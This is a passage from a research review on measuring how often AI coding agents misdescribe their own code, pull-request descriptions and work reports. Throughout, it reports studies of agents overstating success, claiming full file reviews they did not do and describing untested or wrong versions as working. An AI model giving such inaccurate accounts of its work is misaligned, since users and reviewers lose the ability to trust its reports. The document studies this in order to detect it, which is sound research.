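PaLM 2-S gained nothing from its own descriptions, while DeepSeek-Coder gained 30 percentage points. But a failed round trip doesn't show whether the description or the new code was wrong, because the method measures describing and coding together, as Allamanis and colleagues acknowledge. The original problems also include worked examples, which make them easier to code from than a one-sentence description.

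### When the model wrote the code itself

All the results so far concern code that the model received from someone else. *Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's own code. In its IdentityChain framework, a model writes a program for a problem, describes it in a new docstring, and then writes a second program from that docstring. IdentityChain runs both programs on the same test inputs and computes the share of inputs on which their outputs match, including any error messages. It can repeat the cycle any number of times.

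Consistency is measured against the model's first program, not the original problem, so the model can be wrong about the problem and still be consistent. This is the right standard for a self-description.

Min and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-4, on HumanEval and on 257 problems from MBPP, another set of Python problems. No model was always consistent with itself, and the models that solved more problems were not necessarily more consistent. In their main example, GPT-3.5 solved a problem and described its solution correctly, but then wrote a faulty program from its own docstring, so the inconsistency did not come from a misdescription.

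A made-up example shows how the comparison can go wrong in both directions. Suppose a model writes this function and describes it as "Return the largest even number in the list":

```python
def largest_even(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x % 2 == 0 and x > best: best = x
    return best
```

For the list `[-4, -2]`, the function returns 0 instead of −2, so the description is false. If the second program handles negative numbers correctly, the outputs differ and IdentityChain detects the problem. If the model makes the same mistake again, the outputs match and the false description passes. If the only difference is that the second program raises an error when the list has no even numbers, the outputs differ on a case the description doesn't cover.

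IdentityChain can give a perfect score to a model that describes its own code wrongly. The model always chooses its most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same program. If it ignored its code and repeated the original problem as the description, it would write its first program again, bugs included. Min and colleagues argue that a wrong description is highly unlikely to lead back to a program with the same behaviour, but this is doubtful when one model writes both the programs and the description. This is a serious weakness for measuring self-description, because describing the intention instead of the code is one of the errors such a measurement should detect.

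Later round-trip work has not filled this gap. For instance, *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) requires a model to reverse a computation exactly, with no description in words.

So there is no good figure for how often a model's comments misdescribe code it wrote. IdentityChain pairs a model's descriptions with its own code but doesn't check whether the descriptions are true. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) comes closer by studying the descriptions that coding agents attach to their own changes.

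## Pull-request descriptions and work reports by coding agents

A coding agent usually describes its work in two places besides its code comments. To propose a change to a project, it opens a pull request, a request to merge the change, with a title and description for reviewers. When it finishes a task for a user, it writes a work report. Both describe the agent's own work, unlike most of the comments in the experiments so far.

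A pull-request description can be checked against the diff, the list of lines that the change adds and removes. A work report can be checked against the trajectory, which also contains the commands the agent ran and their results. The choice of evidence matters because many claims concern things that no diff contains. Here is a made-up description, with the evidence that could settle each claim on the right:

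```text
Retry failed uploads
- Retries an upload up to three times        the diff
- Adds a test for the retry                  the diff
- All tests pass                             the trajectory
- Uploads no longer fail on slow networks    a run on a slow network
```

A reviewer who has only the diff cannot check the third claim. Even the agent's trajectory can settle the fourth only if the agent tested on a slow network, real or simulated. In many of the false reports described below, the agent makes a claim like the fourth on evidence that would support only a claim like the third.

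### Scoring pull requests without reading the code

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues examined 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub. They gave each one a score for how well its description fits the change:

```text
score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type
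```

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among the files changed. The task-type part checks whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". A score below 0.61 counts as a serious inconsistency.

If each part runs from 0 to 1, a description that fails the file-type check completely scores at most 0.6, so it is always flagged. A description that fails only one of the other checks can still score 0.7 and pass. The score is therefore most sensitive to descriptions that mention tests when no test file has changed.

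No part of the score depends on what the code does. Suppose an agent submits this change with the description "Fix the crash on empty lists and add a test":

```diff
# mean.py
- return sum(xs) / len(xs)
+ return sum(xs) / max(len(xs), 0)
# test_mean.py
+ assert mean([2, 4]) == 3
```

The new code still divides by zero when the list is empty, because it uses 0 where it should use 1. But the description could get a perfect score, because a test file has changed and the wording suits a bug fix. Conversely, a short, accurate description of a large change can lose points for scope. Gong and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses.

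The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The table compares the five agents and shows what happened to their flagged and unflagged requests.

| Agent | Flagged | Accepted, unflagged | Accepted, flagged | Hours to merge, unflagged | Hours to merge, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 8.7% | 59.4% | 3.4% | 70.2 | 24.0 |
| Cursor | 4.5% | 73.3% | 67.7% | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| Claude Code | 0.9% | 69.3% | 50.0% | 31.4 | 6.1 |
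| OpenAI Codex | 0.8% | 87.2% | 62.5% | 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Devin | 0.4% | 58.3% | 45.5% | 21.8 | 14.4 |

To test the score, two people labelled 600 of the pull requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. When only the misaligned ones counted as inconsistent, the score had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.55. These figures imply that 42 of the 600 were misaligned, and that the score flagged 23 of them, missed 19 and wrongly flagged 8 others. With only 42 cases, the true recall could plausibly be from 0.40 to 0.69.

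Recall among all 23,247 requests could also be lower than in the sample. The team chose the 600 sampled requests partly by score, to cover the whole range, whereas nearly all pull requests score above the threshold. Even a small share of misaligned descriptions among the 22,841 unflagged requests would outnumber the 406 flagged ones. The 1.7% is therefore only the share flagged by the score, and estimating the rate of false descriptions would require correcting for both wrongly flagged and missed descriptions. The 1.7% also excludes partially aligned descriptions by design.

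### Claims of changes that nobody made

The two readers also sorted 432 partially aligned or misaligned pull requests by type of mismatch. Of these 432, 45.4% described changes that were not in the diff, the most common type. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or generic descriptions. These shares partly reflect the score, because the team had added 374 flagged pull requests to the sample of 600 before sorting.

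Among Copilot's problem cases, 74.0% described changes that were missing from the code. Some of these descriptions may have been plans. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for phrases such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or "I'm starting to work on it". An agent that opens a pull request before it writes any code has to describe what it intends to do, and if it then stops, the plan remains as a false description. A docstring can be ambiguous in the same way. Abandoned plans would also help to explain why projects accepted only 8 of Copilot's 234 flagged requests, since there is no reason to merge an empty change.

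Overall, projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. Part of the gap is because more than half of the flagged requests came from Copilot, and projects accepted Copilot's requests less often even when they weren't flagged. If projects had accepted each agent's flagged requests as often as its unflagged ones, they would have accepted about 69% of the flagged requests. The mix of agents accounts for about 11 of the 52 percentage points, and most of the rest comes from Copilot's flagged requests.

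The evidence on merge times is weaker. Flagged requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for other requests. But the difference is statistically significant only for Codex. For Copilot, Claude Code and Devin, flagged requests merged faster than others, though there were only 14 of them. A regression that controls for the agent still links a low score to slower merging, but this result may mostly reflect Codex, which produced 77 of the merged flagged requests.

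The average of 55.8 hours also depends heavily on a few requests. It covers 115 merged requests, while the figures by agent cover 112 and imply an average of about 34 hours. The three missing requests must have averaged about five weeks. Without such extreme cases in either group, flagged requests took about 2.7 times as long as the others, down from 3.5 times.

### Two studies that found descriptions and changes aligned

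Two other studies of agents' pull requests reached a more favourable conclusion by measuring similarity. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people. They used CodeBERT, a neural network for code and text, to convert each description and each diff into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the two lists were on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. Ogenrwot and Businge concluded that agents' descriptions are generally consistent with the edits.

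A similarity of 0.936 is hard to interpret without scores for descriptions paired with the wrong diffs, especially since the lowest score for any agent's request was 0.72. CodeBERT similarity was also one of the nine techniques that failed to separate accurate from inaccurate comments in the experiment by Kang and colleagues. The scores also cover only merged requests, which leaves out most of the requests with the worst descriptions because projects had rejected them.

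In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared each pull request's description with its commit messages, the short notes stored with each saved change. The median similarity was 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people. If an agent wrote both texts, the score measures its consistency, and a false claim repeated in both would raise it. They also compared each commit message with one that another model generated from the diff, and agents scored slightly higher than people (0.72 against 0.68). Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness.

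Gong and colleagues tested a similarity measure of the same general kind, based on a different network, as a detector of misdescriptions in the hand-labelled sample of 600 requests. It flagged about 400 of them with a precision of 0.08, hardly better than the 0.07 expected from picking requests at random. So the high similarity scores are compatible with a misdescription rate of 1.7%, or one several times higher.

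All three studies use the same dataset, AIDev. Pham and Ghaleb report that its pull requests by agents date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the results don't cover the agents of 2026.

### What agents get wrong in work reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports from real sessions between developers and agents. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or it goes beyond what the records establish. This tests output accuracy rather than process faithfulness, despite the word "unfaithful".

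They first collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They classified 339 such claims, some in more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent announced that all changes to a web page were in place, but the page's own add and edit forms still had the old text fields |
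| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported that a list had grown from 6 tasks to 14, when it contained 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed a silent audio player on one browser function, without any test that isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent said a fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

In one case of overstated success, the user wanted changes added to an existing pull request. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, pushed the result to the project's server and reported "Done". But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project:

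```text
The pull request tracked:   contributor's fork, original branch
The agent pushed to:        main project, a new branch
```

The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent tried pushing to the branch name it expected, but that changed nothing. It eventually realized it had been using the wrong copy of the project. It then connected to the fork and pushed the merged changes there. A final check showed that the pull request contained the changes and was ready to merge.

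The agent had merged the changes and the tests had passed, but "Done" was false because the changes hadn't reached the place the user asked for. A check that only runs the tests, or only looks for a push, would miss this error.

In another case, an agent added calls that were supposed to create missing database tables, and told the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and saw the same errors. The routine behind those calls threw away every piece of the database script, because each piece began with a comment. A made-up Python routine with the same flaw might look like this:

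```python
for chunk in script.split(";"):
    if chunk.strip().startswith("--"): continue   # skip comments
    db.execute(chunk)
```

In this version, even the code comment is false, because the line skips both the comments and the commands that follow them. The agent had made the edit and inferred from this that it would have the intended effect. Yang and colleagues found 56 claims that, like this one, treat an intermediate step as proof of a further result.

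The 69.3% is based on errors that users noticed and agents admitted. A user who restarts a server and sees the old error will probably complain, but users can easily miss a wrong task count. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all false claims than of these errors.

Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user (median 3). The recorded time for the agent's responses and commands averaged 12.7 minutes (median 5.6). These figures include finishing or repairing the work, which would have been necessary even if the first report had been honest.

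### How many reports contain an unfaithful claim

To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate sample of 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations with coding agents, and selected one report from each session where possible. They removed texts that were not work reports or whose status was unclear, which left 435. One researcher compared each report with the trajectory that preceded it, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), with a range of about 33% to 42% from sampling error alone.

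To apply the label "unfaithful", the readers had to find evidence against a claim, or a specific assertion that went beyond the records. A missing test was not enough. They left a claim unresolved if the evidence was unavailable. The 435 reports in the sample may include more than 162 unfaithful ones, because a report was not counted as unfaithful if its claims were all judged sound or unresolved, or if the team didn't pick out its false claim for checking.

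Other features of the sample limit how far the rate generalises. SWE-chat contains sessions from developers who work on public projects and agreed to have their sessions logged, and it may lack sessions whose results they abandoned. Because the sample includes one report per session, a report from a long session was less likely to be chosen than the only report from a short one. Yang and colleagues present the 37.24% as a description of their sample, not an estimate for the whole collection.

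The rate also depends on counting whole reports rather than individual claims. Later in the study, the team used 2,356 claims with definite labels, and their reported scores imply that 484 of these (21%) were unfaithful. In the full sample, 62 reports had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more, so those 57 contain at least two thirds of the unfaithful claims. An agent that made the same number of errors but spread them over more reports would have a higher rate per report.

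### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues used their categories to build FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the trajectory up to that point, but nothing later, such as a complaint from the user. It picks out the checkable claims and compares each with the records. Using the categories, it checks what the agent observed, which file or version the evidence concerns, how much of the task is complete, and whether the evidence supports any explanation the agent gives. For each claim, it returns a verdict, a reason and the relevant excerpts.

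The comparison is a plain prompt that asks the same model, with the same material, whether it can find any unfaithful claims. The reported scores imply these counts:

| Method | Unfaithful claims flagged, of 484 | Faithful claims flagged, of 1,872 | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 93.06% |
| Plain prompt | 289 | 78 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 80.42% |

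FaithDetector raised the F1 score for unfaithful claims from 67.9% to 88.9%. The F1 score for faithful claims had less room to improve and rose from 92.9% to 97.2%. Macro-F1, the average of the two, therefore rose by about 13 points. The main gain was in recall, as FaithDetector found 132 more unfaithful claims.

In one of these errors, the report described a list as having "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded more items only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, while the plain prompt found no clear problem in that part of the report. FaithDetector also flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent never checked that the file was there. But the human readers accepted this claim, because the file had been absent before the command ran, the command normally creates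 it, and the command had succeeded.

Even the plain prompt did far better than similar prompts did with code comments, where LLaMA and GPT-4.1 flagged most of the functions. The two results are hard to compare directly, because GPT-6 Astra is a much newer model and could search a trajectory for evidence. Yang and colleagues also warn that their own labels may share errors with FaithDetector, so its scores call for caution. The comparison between FaithDetector and the plain prompt doesn't show that the categories caused the improvement, because the two methods also differ in how they list claims and present their answers.

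### Misreporting among users' complaints

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, identified breakdowns by looking for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions, and 16,118 episodes remained after a second pass to remove unsupported cases. Two people reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be real. GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode with one or more types of problem, and 22.58% involved the agent misreporting its own work.

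In one episode, a developer asked an agent to recheck every part of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database lacked a column that the feature needed.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of reports, so it can change even when agents misreport just as often. Suppose users object to 40 false reports and 137 other problems, which makes misreporting 22.6% of all complaints. If the other problems then fall to 91 while false reports stay at 40, the share rises to about 31%.

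Tang and colleagues report that the share of episodes with misreporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026. The number of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so the larger share does not show that misreporting became more frequent. Command-line sessions also became more common, and misreporting makes up a larger share of complaints there (26.66%) than in code editors (20.36%). The share still rose within each setting, but not by a statistically significant amount.

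A study of complaints also misses false reports that nobody challenged. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their sample of 435 by checking reports whether or not the user objected. However, they took the 339 admitted claims from the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected.

### Completion claims in controlled tests

In controlled tests, Wang, Qian and colleagues (*AgentSWE*, 2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with their trajectories, the finished code and the feedback they had received. These records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve existing ones.

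The records contradicted 9 of the 40 reports that described the work as complete (23%) and none of the 21 that described a partial result or a failure.

Wang and colleagues did not count a report as false just because the finished agent later failed their tests, since its builder couldn't have known the results. In one of the nine cases, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output for both of its practice cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. In four of the six false reports on new agents, the builder reported that its code worked without having run the final version.

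A report can also be wrong because it describes a different version of the program from the one delivered. GPT-5.5 revised a program over several rounds, and the test system automatically selected the third-round version because it had scored best. The final report described improvements made to a file in the fourth round. In the selected version, that file was identical to the one GPT-5.5 had started with.

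The finished agents also misreported their work. Coding agents had made 33 of them by modifying existing products, and 13 of these claimed results that their own logs or files contradicted. This figure is higher partly because each finished agent ran on six test cases and was counted if it made even one false claim. The false claims came from the finished agents reporting on their own runs, not from the coding agents that modified them.

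*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) used a simpler task to make checking easier. Twelve models were asked to review sets of files and explain what they had covered. A file counted as read if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left some files unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%.

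Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 each misled the user in about 76% of their incomplete reviews, but usually in different ways. Fable falsely claimed full coverage in 74% of its incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in 2%. Grok made the false claim in only 10% and didn't mention the gap in 66%.

The false claims also made the reviews less reliable without the user being able to tell. Agents that claimed complete coverage missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for those that had opened every file. The rates should not be applied to ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues designed large sets of files after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

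### What developers' system cards measure

AI companies have begun to measure the same problem in their system cards, the documents they publish on a new model's abilities and safety. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 cards include scores for false claims that a task is complete, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success as an unwanted behaviour in coding work.

Digital Applied (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries in 65.2% of cases, Fable 5 in 4.6% and Opus 4.8 in 3.7%. However, progress may not be steady. In a later system card, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to state things it knows to be false.

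Fable's figure was 4.6% in this test and 74% in the file reviews, and one likely reason for the difference is that failures are easier to notice in Anthropic's test, where they are part of the session that the model has to summarise. In a file review, nothing marks a skipped file, so the agent has to compare what it read with the full list before it can report the gap. A model could be willing to report the failures it notices and still give a false account because it doesn't check.

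None of these tests requires a judgment about whether the model meant to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026), for instance, defines a completion report as unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task but the trajectory does not show that it did. This definition is easy to apply, but it would not classify the report that counted 14 tasks instead of 10 as unfaithful if the agent had completed what the user asked for.

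### Why the rates are not rival estimates

It would be a mistake to treat 1.7%, 22.58% and 37.24% as three attempts to measure one quantity, with the truth somewhere between them.

| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Descriptions that score below a threshold | 23,247 pull requests | 1.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes that involve misreporting | 16,118 episodes of complaint | 22.58% |
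| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 435 work reports | 37.24% |

The first and third rates, 1.7% and 37.24%, measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that agents are more honest in pull requests than in conversation. Pull-request descriptions and work reports contain different kinds of claims, and the agents come from different periods. More importantly, the check on pull requests is much less demanding. If an agent changed the right kinds of file but described a repair that doesn't work, the description would probably pass the pull-request check, while a reader with the trajectory could label the same claim unfaithful. The third rate also includes claims that may be true but that the evidence did not support.

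The second rate can't be converted into either of the others without knowing how often users notice a false report, how often they then object, and how many other complaints they make. If only one of the 435 work reports had been false, and a user's objection to it had been the only complaint, misreporting would have made up 100% of complaints.

To compare pull-request descriptions with work reports, researchers would need to collect both from the same tasks, divide them into claims and check each claim against the diff and the trajectory. They could also check the comments in the new code, which none of these studies counted separately, and then measure how often an agent repeats the same false claim in all three places.

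## From detector output to a rate of self-misdescription

Most of the tools for measuring how often a model's comments misdescribe its own code already exist. A researcher could collect code and comments from one model, run a detector on them, correct the result for the detector's errors, and test what explains the false comments. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, on exam answers, work reports and other text, but no published study appears to have combined them for comments.

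### Choosing what to count

The unit should be one checkable claim rather than one comment. Take this made-up function:

```python
def top_scores(scores):
    """Return the three highest scores, largest first.
    Return an empty list if there are no scores."""
    return sorted(scores)[-3:]
```

Two of the docstring's three claims are true, since the function returns the three highest scores and returns an empty list when there are no scores. The claim about order is false, because the function puts the scores in ascending order, so `top_scores([5, 9, 7, 8])` gives `[7, 8, 9]`. Only one claim in three is false, but a count by comment would record the whole docstring as false. Counting whole comments therefore penalises a model for explaining more, and the 37.24% figure for work reports has the same problem.

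The sample should be a random selection of the functions that one version of a model wrote for ordinary tasks, along with each task's trajectory. It should include functions that the model left without a comment, because otherwise a model that comments only on easy code would look more accurate than it is.

### Correcting the flag rate

A detector's flags include false alarms and leave out the false comments it misses. If we know how often it makes each error, we can work backwards from the flag rate to the prevalence:

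```text
flag rate  = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)
```

The first line adds the correct flags to the false alarms, and the second solves for prevalence. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, which researchers call judges. A detector that uses a language model to check comments is also a judge.

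Suppose a detector with error rates like CASCADE's, a recall of 0.21 and a specificity of 0.96, flags 6% of a model's comments. The share of false comments is then (0.06 − 0.04)/(0.21 − 0.04), or about 12%. In 1,000 comments, about 118 would be false, and the detector would flag 25 of them along with 35 of the 882 accurate ones. The true rate is about twice the flag rate, even though more than half of the flags are false alarms. This example counts comments because CASCADE gives one verdict per comment. A detector that judges single claims would need its own error rates.

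The result depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 6% |
| 0.96 | 12% |
| 0.97 | 17% |

Each percentage point of specificity moves the estimate by five or six points, because the formula divides a small difference by another small number. Kiecker and colleagues report a specificity of 0.97 for CASCADE on their balanced set and 0.96 on their larger one. Using the second figure instead of the first lowers the estimate from 17% to 12%. If the specificity is below 0.94, the formula gives a negative prevalence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviews of scientific papers overlap, sets such results to zero. Such a zero means only that false alarms could account for all the flags.

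Recall is uncertain too, because it is estimated from only 71 false comments, of which CASCADE found 15. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for sampling error in all three inputs. If the detector checks 1,000 comments and its error rates are estimated from 71 false and 639 sound ones, the interval for the rate of false comments runs from 0% to about 24%. Checking an unlimited number of comments would narrow it only to between 1% and 20%, because the detector's error rates would still be uncertain.

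A better detector makes the correction much more stable. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. Its classifier had a recall of 0.825 and a specificity of 0.942, and the correction raised the observed rate only from 26.1% to 26.5%. The change was small partly because false alarms and misses cancel out when about a quarter of the cases are positive. If the same classifier had flagged 6% of the skills, the corrected rate would have been 0.3%.

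### Why the error rates must come from the model's own comments

CASCADE's recall and specificity were measured on comments that people wrote, and most of the comments treated as accurate were only assumed to be accurate. If some of these are false, CASCADE's flags on them count as false alarms, and its true specificity is higher than reported.

A model's comments on its own new code may contain quite different errors from those in human programmers' comments. When Kang and colleagues ran existing detectors on comments by GPT-3, none of the scores were significantly related to the comments' accuracy. A detector's recall is also an average over kinds of error. For example, CASCADE rarely catches references to methods that don't exist. If a model invents method names more often than human programmers do, CASCADE's recall for that model will be lower than the published figure, and a correction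 based on that figure will underestimate how often the model misdescribes its code.

The correction fails completely when a detector never flags anything, because its flag rate would be zero at any prevalence. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which people confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the model judge behind the check noted a suspected bug in 125, but the program that decided whether a conversation had failed did not read those notes. The error rates therefore have to describe the whole detector, including whatever turns the model's answer into a flag.

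A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. A comparison of false comments by two models could go wrong in the same way if one model's style is easier for the detector to check.

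Recall may also be lower if the detector uses the model that wrote the comments, because the model can repeat its own mistakes. *Coding Triangle* (2025) compared how often models' programs passed tests the same model wrote with how often they passed the true tests. When the model supplied both the inputs and the expected results, the pass rate was up to 40% higher than on the true tests. When the model supplied only random inputs and a correct solution supplied the expected results, the pass rate was at most 5% higher. This suggests that the repeated mistakes are mostly in the expected results.

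The study therefore needs a hand-checked sample of the target model's own comments. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing this sample by the same random procedure as the main sample, because using error rates from whatever labelled data is available can make the correction inaccurate. The people labelling the comments should not see the detector's results, and they should be able to run the code.

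### What a detector adds to a hand count

Once people are reading a random sample of comments, they can estimate the rate without a detector by counting the false ones. If they read 400 and find 48 false, the estimate is 12%, give or take about 3 points.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive a formula for when a corrected judge needs fewer hand labels than a direct count. With the CASCADE-like figures above, the corrected judge would need about 16 times as many labels as a direct count for the same precision. Choi and colleagues also tested 56 pairs of models, in which one model judged the other's answers to exam questions. Using the judge reduced the number of labels needed in only 6 pairs. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly but would have needed four times as many labels as a direct count. GPT-5.5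 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right nearly as often.

A detector can still help if it adjusts the hand count instead of replacing it. In prediction-powered inference, the estimate is:

```text
share of false comments in the hand-checked sample
+ λ × (flag rate in all comments − flag rate in the hand-checked sample)
```

Suppose the detector flags 6% of all comments but only 5% of the 400 that people read. The sample probably has a slightly lower share of contradictory comments than the full set, so the method raises the hand-counted rate by the one-point difference multiplied by a weight, λ. The best value of λ depends on how accurate the flags are. With error rates like CASCADE's it is about 0.3, which raises a hand count of 12% to 12.3%. For a useless detector it is zero, which leaves the hand count unchanged.

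*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the simple version, with λ fixed at 1, is more precise than the classical correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues defend the classical correction because it remains unbiased when errors are more common in the hand-checked set than in the population, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. This is useful when the labelled data comes from somewhere else, but it matters little here because the hand-checked comments would be a random sample of the same population.

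A more accurate detector saves more hand labelling. With CASCADE's error rates, prediction-powered inference would reduce the number of hand labels needed by only about 5%. With the recall of 0.87 and specificity of 0.98 that FaithDetector achieved on claims in work reports, the reduction would be about three quarters. Nobody has measured FaithDetector's accuracy on code comments, so a first study should plan to label enough comments by hand to estimate the rate without a detector.

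The confidence interval should also account for correlated errors, because a model that misunderstands one library may make the same false claim in ten functions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers rather than individual pairs of review comments. A study of code comments could resample whole projects.

### Asking the model again

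Even an exact rate would not explain why the comments are false. The model may have misread its code, or it may have described the code wrongly despite being able to read it correctly.

To separate these cases, a researcher can give the model `top_scores` in a new session, without the docstring, and ask in what order the scores come out. If the model answers "largest first" again, the false comment probably reflects a misreading. If it answers "smallest first", the model can describe the function, and something other than a misreading caused the false comment.

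Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, make a similar comparison for factual statements. They pressure a model to say something false and separately ask it about the same fact in neutral terms. They ask the neutral question three times, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and treat inconsistent answers as a sign that the model has no settled belief. They count a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief. Larger models gave more accurate neutral answers but were not more honest under pressure. Similarly, a falling error rate in newer models' comments could come entirely from better reading of code.

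The neutral question is still needed when the original task is repeated, because a false description that recurs in every run can be an honest misunderstanding. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran coding agents five times on each task. On many tasks, an agent submitted five plausible changes that all failed because it repeated the same misinterpretation. This pattern accounted for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 80% of Llama 4's.

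A correct answer in the new session is limited evidence because a direct question about order draws the model's attention to the one detail that matters. The model may then notice something it overlooked when it wrote the whole docstring. A fairer test is to ask for a complete description first and then ask the specific question.

### Swapping the authors

To find out whether models describe their own code better or worse than other code, a researcher can have two models describe each other's functions as well as their own. These made-up rates of false claims show why both models have to do both jobs:

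| | Code by model A | Code by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Described by model A | 8% | 5% |
| Described by model B | 7% | 4% |

Both models make false claims more often about model A's code than about model B's, by 3 points in B's case. This suggests that A's code is harder to describe, so A's higher rate on its own code doesn't show an effect of authorship. If B's rate on A's code had been 4%, there would have been some evidence that being the author matters. Each of the four combinations of describing model and code author needs its own hand-checked sample, for the reason Fiedler's biology example illustrates.

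All four descriptions should come from new sessions that contain only the finished code. The researcher can then also compare A's new description of its own code with the comment it wrote during the original task, to test the effect of having the plan and drafts in view.

### Recording which came first

The mismatch between the docstring of `top_scores` and its code is a coding error if the model wrote the docstring first, and a false report if it wrote the code first. Both belong in the overall rate, but a study of how accurately models report their work should count them separately.

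If a company hides the drafts that would show whether the model wrote the code or the docstring first, the researcher can ask for them in separate steps and randomly choose the order for each function.

A comment written as a plan, such as "largest first", can become a report if the model checks it against the finished code before delivery and leaves it in place. Agents sometimes see a mismatch and leave it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep building on their own code, describes an agent that got NaN where the documentation specified 0. The agent accepted the NaN because code from the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. A study could ask every model to review its comments before delivery, so that each remaining claim has had the same chance of correction.

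### Varying what honesty would reveal

The remaining control tests whether a model describes its work less accurately when the truth would expose a failure. The model's `top_scores` function could stay the same in two versions of a task. In the first, the user says that a release depends on getting the largest score first, so an accurate docstring would reveal that the function is wrong. In the second, the user has no preference. If "largest first" appears in the docstring more often in the first version, pressure to look successful is a possible cause.

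*Multi-step SWE* examined a sample of 2,157 final reports by coding agents. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and named no failing check. In another 26%, it named specific failures and stopped anyway. Some of the agents in the first group may have hidden a problem, while others may not have known about it, and observation alone can't establish which.

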